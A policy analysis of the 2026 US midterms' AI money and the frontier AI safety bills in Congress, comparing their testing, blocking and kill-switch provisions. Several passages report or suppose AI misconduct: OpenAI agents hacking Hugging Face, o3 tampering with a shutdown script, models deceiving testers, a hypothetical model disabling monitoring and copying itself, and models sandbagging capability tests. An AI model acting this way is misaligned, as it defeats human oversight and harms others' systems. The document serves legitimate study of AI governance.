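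These records are less impressive than they look, because a committee can raise its success rate by giving to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Supporting a likely winner can still be useful, because a new member of Congress may remember who helped, but the win does not show that the money changed the result or that voters liked the candidate's views on AI.

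Leading the Future had promised to oppose candidates of either party who favored regulation, but by July it had spent nothing against any Republican. In Texas, where American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI groups' spending on congressional races through mid-March, the network had spent only to support Republicans. Republicans who wanted safety rules therefore had little direct evidence that the industry would try to defeat them.

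Leading the Future may have held back from attacking Republican candidates because hardly any had made AI safety central to a campaign. It may also have wanted to avoid a fight inside the president's party while Trump was already doing what it wanted. If so, it could stop holding back once enough Republicans threatened to vote for binding rules.

### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, by the count Sataua cites. The two main networks spent $50.7 million of that in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October, according to Sledge. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI systems they had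 not asked for.

In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. It could spend that money in 2028, so Republicans who expect to be on the ballot then may still face it.

Among competitive races, the industry spent the most in South Carolina, where American Mission and a committee favoring data centers put $4.8 million into supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. In Montana, American Mission spent about $590,000 on the Republican House candidate Aaron Flint, who conceded after trailing by almost six points.

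The safeguards side did little better with Republicans. Defending Our Values spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer in Florida's 25th District, but he lost to Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported with about $260,000. Defending Our Values also spent about $274,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won.

In the Florida race, the committee that wanted stronger AI rules backed the Republican and the industry backed the Democrat, so the fight between the networks matched the parties poorly. Overall, though, industry groups helped Republicans more. Rouhandeh counted $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats late in the campaign. He also found that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Public First had spent almost nothing against Republicans by July, so most of those attacks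 must have come later or from other groups. Either way, a Republican who saw the attacks could reasonably conclude that AI skeptics wanted his party to lose.

### Whether AI decided any race

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least 258 House seats, their largest majority since 1992 (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026), and will hold 56 Senate seats, including two senators who sit with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

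South Carolina offers the best evidence that AI changed a result. Andrews made the industry's support for Graham a theme of her campaign, and on the same day voters around the country rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The race was close enough that Graham would have won if about one voter in 45 had switched to him from Andrews, and anger about data centers could plausibly have moved that many people. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that this anger helped Democrats in several important races.

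Democrats won almost everywhere. They flipped nine Republican Senate seats, including one in Kansas, which had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1932. Stanton and Bickerton (2026), in *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, point to Trump's unpopularity and anger over fuel prices and living costs. Those causes applied in every state, so Graham could have lost even without money from AI companies. They would also explain why most Republicans backed by AI groups in competitive races lost, whichever side of the AI debate the money came from.

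The industry's overall record is also poor evidence of what voters thought about AI. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that cryptocurrency and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency groups, which spent $64 million in Ohio's Senate race alone. The losses do show that industry spending could not overcome a bad year for Republicans.

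The ballot measures are the most direct evidence, because voters were deciding on AI infrastructure rather than choosing between parties. Forty defeats out of 41 would be hard to explain without opposition from many Republicans, unless nearly every measure was in a strongly Democratic area. But people can oppose a data center because of noise, water or electricity prices and still want it built in the next county. None of the races described here was decided by concern about loss of control over AI, so a legislator would be guessing if he treated the election as a mandate to prevent it.

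Accepting AI industry money became a liability in at least one major race, and the candidate lost despite the money. That makes it somewhat less politically risky for Republicans to disappoint the industry, but it gives them no reason to vote for safety testing.

### The votes a bill needs in 2027

The new Congress meets in January 2027. The next table assumes that every Democrat supports a bill, every member votes and Democrats hold exactly 258 House seats.

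| Stage | Republicans needed in 2025–26 | Republicans needed from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House passage | 5 | 0 |
| Senate cloture (60 votes) | 13 | 4 |
| Senate passage under reconciliation | 4 | 0 |
| House override of a veto | 76 | 32 |
| Senate override of a veto | 20 | 11 |

A Democratic-backed AI bill that Trump would sign thus needs only four Republican senators, compared with 13 in the old Senate. Two obvious candidates are Hawley, who has sponsored a testing bill since 2025, and Kennedy, who tried to pass a kill switch requirement in September. Advocates would need two more of the remaining 42 Republicans. That is much easier than persuading the business-minded middle of the party, whose votes a bill needed before.

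The calculation assumes that Democrats stay united, which is doubtful. Leading the Future also supports Democrats, and a bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who opposes it. If five Democrats defected, the bill would need nine Republicans. A bill that blocks state AI laws would be especially likely to divide Democrats.

Democrats will also choose the committee chairs and control the floor. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell is the senior Democrat, and Republican leaders will no longer be able to block a vote on a bill by not scheduling it. Preemption will be harder to pass on the industry's terms because, with 44 Republican senators, a bill will need at least 16 Democrats to end debate, up from seven, so Democrats can demand substantial federal rules in return.

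Some of the Republicans most willing to break with their party on AI are leaving the Senate. Susan Collins, who opposed the 2025 moratorium, lost her seat in Maine, and Thom Tillis, who publicly contradicted Trump on AI risk, is retiring. The Republicans who survived such a bad election tend to represent safer states, where a primary challenger endorsed by the president is a bigger threat than a Democrat. So although a bill needs fewer Republican votes than before, those votes may be harder to win.

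Democrats could remove the need for Republican votes at cloture by abolishing the filibuster, but they have not decided to do so. On December 1 they reelected Chuck Schumer as their Senate leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to end the rule, and Schumer has refused to commit either way, according to Mesa's *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Changing the rule might not achieve much before 2029 anyway, because Trump could veto whatever passed, as Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out.

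Democrats could use reconciliation to fund alignment research or a larger testing office without Republican votes, but here too the president would have to sign the bill.

The veto is therefore the largest obstacle to any AI law that Trump opposes. Overriding it would take 11 Republican senators, a quarter of those remaining, and 32 House Republicans, about 18% of the party's members there. In September, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers across both chambers told MS NOW that they took AI risk seriously. Even if all of them returned in January and voted to override, they would be far too few. Voting to override the president is also much harder than contradicting him in an interview.

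## The bills, from September 2025 to December 2026

Members of Congress wrote at least eight proposals on frontier models between September 2025 and December 2026, and none passed either chamber. The proposals became much stronger over that time. The earliest would have let the government test a dangerous model but not stop it, while one of the latest would let the government stop the model and slow work on its successor.

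### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley introduced the earliest of these bills, written with Blumenthal, on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems. Every developer of such a system would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights (the numbers adjusted during training and needed to run the model). A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

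Romney's 2024 bill left out loss of control, but Hawley's makes it central. The department would help Congress determine whether AI could "exceed human oversight or operational control". It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", which is unusual in a Republican's bill, even as a subject for study.

The bill sets no passing score, though, so a developer that cooperates with the tests could release a system that does terribly on them. The program would mainly produce information. OpenAI took a similar position in June 2026, when it asked for mandatory testing by CAISI but opposed letting the office "approve or block deployments", as Transformer reported. Under the bill, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed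 it.

The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and it was still waiting when Hawley asked Senate leaders for a vote a year later.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before it is introduced. Their partners included two more Republicans and two more Democrats. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), frontier developers would have to disclose information about their models, obtain a third-party audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the duties on large developers would start at $500 million in annual revenue.

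The government would license private companies, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, to do the auditing. They would judge both whether a developer followed its own safety plan and whether its precautions were adequate. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Transformer noted that the draft did not otherwise force a company to follow a verifier's recommendations, though an aide to Trahan promised that the final bill would.

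Private verifiers appeal to conservatives who distrust a large regulator. The Washington Examiner article argues for them on the grounds that good tests do not exist yet. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, adds that verifiers would compete on their track records, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may also prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

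On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, although the punishment could come only after a catastrophe.

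The duties increase with a developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations has to publish a report on it and notify the government of serious incidents.
- A developer that took in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI also has to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- A developer that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion also has to hire a licensed verifier.

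Scott Franklin of Florida, one of the Republican sponsors, said this limited the bill to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. One weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

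The bill treats loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. It gives developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. Another post there, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the official who would write nearly all the rules.

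Trahan had revised the bill by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that her version relies on private verifiers, lets the government block dangerous models and leaves stronger state laws in force. The July sponsors had promoted their bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte is not sponsoring the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

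### Kill switches

Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Kennedy's bill, which Rand Paul blocked on the Senate floor in September, would likewise make developers build in a shutdown mechanism (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

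A kill switch is easy to explain to voters, but it helps only if someone knows when to use it. In July, one of OpenAI's agents was inside Hugging Face's systems for more than two days before the main attack. The switch also has to work on a model that interferes with it, as OpenAI's o3 did with a shutdown script in Palisade's test. And a developer cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers. Still, legally requiring companies to be able to shut down their models would give them a reason to study why models resist shutdown.

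### A ban, and a company's own draft

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23 goes much further. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

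The ban also covers systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans. Testers have seen current models deceive people, so the ban could reach products that companies already sell. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Steinhauser is a conservative who runs an organization devoted to this risk, and if he will not endorse the bill, Republican senators are very unlikely to endorse it.

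Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, is near the other extreme. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

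Anthropic's draft accepts in principle a rule that could stop the company's own products, but the word "imminent" sets a threshold that the government would seldom be able to meet. A test showing that a model might escape control within a year would probably not be enough. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" but agreed to revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

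### The two December bills

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without a license from a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Private verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. That could help Schiff persuade Republicans, though none has sponsored the bill.

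Representatives Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act a day earlier. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Hawley had proposed something similar for rogue agents in September.

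Maloy gave modest reasons for sponsoring the bill. She said companies should "show they've done their homework" and that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The White House had helped defeat a frontier model bill in Utah, her home state, in February. She did not mention loss of control, although the bill addresses it more directly than any other bipartisan proposal.

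The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a point that public descriptions of a bill leave open.

| Bill and sponsors | Covers | Who tests | Who can block a model, and on what showing | Penalties and liability | State laws | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers of advanced AI | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | At least $1 million a day | No preemption | Program within 90 days |
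| Great American AI Act draft: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others from both parties | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Licensed private verifiers | A court, at an attorney general's request, if a verifier finds the model too dangerous | $1 million per violation | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years | Funding from fiscal 2027 |
| Kill switch bills: Kennedy (R) in the Senate, Lieu (D) and Moran (R) in the House | Developers of the most powerful systems (House) | Accredited outside auditors (House) | The government, if the model is risky (House) | – | – | – |
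| FRONTIER Act, revised: Trahan (D) | Frontier developers, with duties rising by size (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | The government, if the model is dangerous | Up to $1 million per violation per day (July text) | Stronger state laws survive | Rules in 180 days, safety plans in a year (July text) |
| MONITOR Act: Schiff (D) | Developers of advanced models | Private verifiers | A Commerce Department regulator, by withholding approval | – | Stronger state laws survive | – |
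| SAFE AI Act draft: Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Civil penalties, and liability for models' unintended actions | Stronger state laws survive | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

### One model under three bills

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. In the company's own tests, the model disables monitoring software and tries to copy itself to another server in 2% of runs. The company wants its engineers to use the model for AI research next week and plans to sell it in two months. Assume each bill has been law long enough for all its rules to apply.

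Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company gives the Energy Department whatever access it requests. The department's experts attack the model, confirm the problem and send the company a report with recommended containment measures. The engineers can still start work next week, because the bill restricts only release outside the company. In two months the company can lawfully sell the model even if it hasn't followed the recommendations. Congress learns about the danger when the department next updates its plan, which it does at least once a year.

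The FRONTIER Act would involve more people. The company has to report the risk to the Commerce Department, even if the risk comes only from internal use. Its published safety plan has to explain how it decides whether its own staff may use a model, and it has to follow that plan. Its verifier then judges whether the precautions are adequate, which the July text defines as a comparison of costs and benefits. If *B* is the model's expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the model is acceptable when:

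*B* > *p* × *L*

Suppose the model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the verifier puts the probability of that catastrophe, *p*, at 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the loss is $300 billion and it fails. Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely from a laboratory test, so the result depends heavily on the verifier's judgment. Human extinction is even harder to assess, because there is no agreed value for the loss, *L*. If the verifier finds the precautions inadequate, it recommends corrections, and under Trahan's revision the government could block the model.

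Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before the engineers began using it. If the model failed the federal standards, the company would have to fix it before the engineers could use it. The commerce secretary could also block the sale. If the company released the model and the model attacked someone's computers, the company would be liable even if it had not intended the attack.

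The outcome would be quite different during the SAFE AI Act's first 18 months, before most of its duties applied. The secretary would have only the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as covering "a serious and immediate danger", and a 2% failure rate in a test might not qualify.

### Limiting the pace of AI development

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government, through CAISI, make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models improve or on the inputs it uses to build them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call the act the first bill to deal directly with pacing and with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

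A limit on capabilities targets what people worry about, but it requires measuring those capabilities. If CAISI capped how much a company's models could improve on a set of tests each quarter, the company could make its models underperform, or a model that recognized the tests could underperform on its own. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but limiting them does not account for better methods. If CAISI let a company double its computing power in a year, and better methods tripled what each unit of computing could achieve in that time, the company's effective computing power would grow sixfold.

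The oversight clause may matter more. In fully automated AI research, AI systems would propose experiments, run them, judge the results and train the next model without people making the decisions. CAISI could require a person to approve each large training run, or to understand and sign off on each change to the training method. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let CAISI ban full automation. Much would depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted, since an engineer could approve 10,000 experiments a day without overseeing them.

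The draft allows CAISI to set these limits but does not require it to. Under a president who calls AI risk a hoax, CAISI might well never use the power. Congress could reduce that problem by writing a minimum level of human oversight into the law.

A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems autonomously research and develop new models, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. This bill is much easier for a Republican to support because it mostly collects information. Without that information, a pace limit would be hard to set well.

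### What the bills would do for alignment research

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill authorizes no money, including for alignment research. The June draft has the clearest funding. It would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029 for standards and evaluating AI systems, according to a Roll Call article on ArcaMax. AE Studio had asked for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but even if CAISI had spent all $300 million on alignment, the total would have been about 1% of that project's cost in today's money.

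The bills would mostly make companies pay for alignment work indirectly, because a developer that cannot release or use a model until it meets a safety standard has a strong commercial reason to find out how to control it. The SAFE AI Act gives the strongest incentive, because its standards are binding and apply to internal use. The FRONTIER Act gives a weaker one through verifiers' recommendations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not require a company to change anything in response to the report.

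A standard can also encourage the wrong work. If CAISI tests whether a model resists shutdown in ten known situations, a company can train the model to behave well in those ten. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly guards against this by keeping tests classified and using expert attackers. Neither method guarantees that a model will behave well in a situation no tester thought of, so direct research funding would still be useful.

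### Objections

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. The burden would be serious for a startup, but the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day, and those companies can afford an audit. The fines seem too small, because a $1 million daily penalty would add only about 11% to such a company's AI spending, and a company might choose to pay it if the model were profitable enough.

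Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, said it was uncertain whether the federal government had a legal way to slow the whole AI industry, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Congress could create one by statute, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce. An explicit clause like the one in the SAFE AI Act would also be much more likely to survive a court challenge than an agency's claim that an old law already gives it that power.

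Free speech is a harder problem for the MONITOR Act, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone publishes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but that the government may regulate code for what it does. A license based on whether a model can attack a hospital would therefore be easier to defend than one based on the content of the model's output.

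The FRONTIER Act also has a smaller legal weakness. It creates an under secretary in one line, which doesn't require Senate confirmation. The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm principal officers, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint lesser ones. A company could argue that an under secretary who writes binding rules for a whole industry is too powerful for the commerce secretary to appoint alone. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that requires confirmation.

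A limit on the growth of capabilities would slow American developers while Chinese ones continued. This objection is much weaker against testing, which takes weeks, than against the SAFE AI Act's pacing power. The bill's supporters can reply that CAISI would set the limits and could loosen them if China caught up. Amodei would prefer a verifiable pause that included China, but thinks that unlikely. According to Newsweek, he said on X that chip controls, better security and action against companies that copy American models could slow China enough to let democracies pace themselves. If those measures fail, an American limit would reduce the danger from American models but could leave China in the lead.

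The people most worried about AI object that the SAFE AI Act would start too late. If a president signed it in June 2027, most of its duties would begin 18 months later, in December 2028, a month before the next president took office. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The government needs time to hire evaluators, write standards and take public comments, and badly written rules would be easy to challenge. But 18 months is three times what the FRONTIER Act allows for its main regulations. The sponsors could keep the longer period for complicated standards but require incident reports and access for evaluators much sooner.

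### Why the bills stalled

The June draft had the broadest support from both parties, yet House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Transformer attributed their opposition to reluctance to give Republicans a win before the midterms. They also had a substantive objection, because the draft would have blocked state laws on AI "development" for three years and could have blocked some child safety laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both want stronger rules, also opposed it.

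Supporters thought the draft divided authority sensibly between the federal government and the states. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that states would have kept most of their authority over how people use AI. Leicht argued that passing the draft would start building the federal capacity to oversee AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress would waste time. Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical and did not save the draft. Some senior Republicans thought its preemption was too narrow.

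It is unclear whether the Democrats chose well. They won both chambers in November, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would preempt stronger state laws. But at least three Republicans had sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of those three bills now. The Democrats have stronger bills, but they lost at least six months and most of their Republican sponsors, whose support matters a great deal if Trump vetoes what Congress passes.

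In the Senate, negotiators from both parties came close to releasing a bill of their own. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce it within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The talks stalled that month, despite the attack on Hugging Face. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, described the general problem by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

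Committee politics slowed the House bills too. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees and was still pending in Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The new caucus

Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help Congress act faster. According to Newsweek, it would be the first caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI, and would also aim to keep America competitive. Whitesides wants "smart, targeted solutions" and rejects a choice between doing nothing and banning AI. He says "safe, secure, and controllable AI" is the only way to get the technology's full benefits.

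A caucus is an informal group and cannot send a bill to the floor, but this one can bring together people who have been writing separate bills. Beyer has the SAFE AI Act and Moran has the kill switch bill. They could combine the two, for example by having government evaluators check that a developer's shutdown mechanism works. Moran's support would also give the SAFE AI Act a second Republican supporter.

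Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a more powerful joint House-Senate committee, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The atomic energy committee could send its own bills to the House and Senate, a power joint committees rarely have. A similar committee for AI could avoid some of the delays that the FRONTIER Act faced, but existing committee chairs would have to give up some jurisdiction to create it.

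Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, expects little from these efforts. He thinks technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the campaigns of the legislators who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in reply to Amodei. Anthropic's leaked draft supports his first claim, but the SAFE AI Act is much harder to explain that way because it could stop Anthropic from selling or even using a model.
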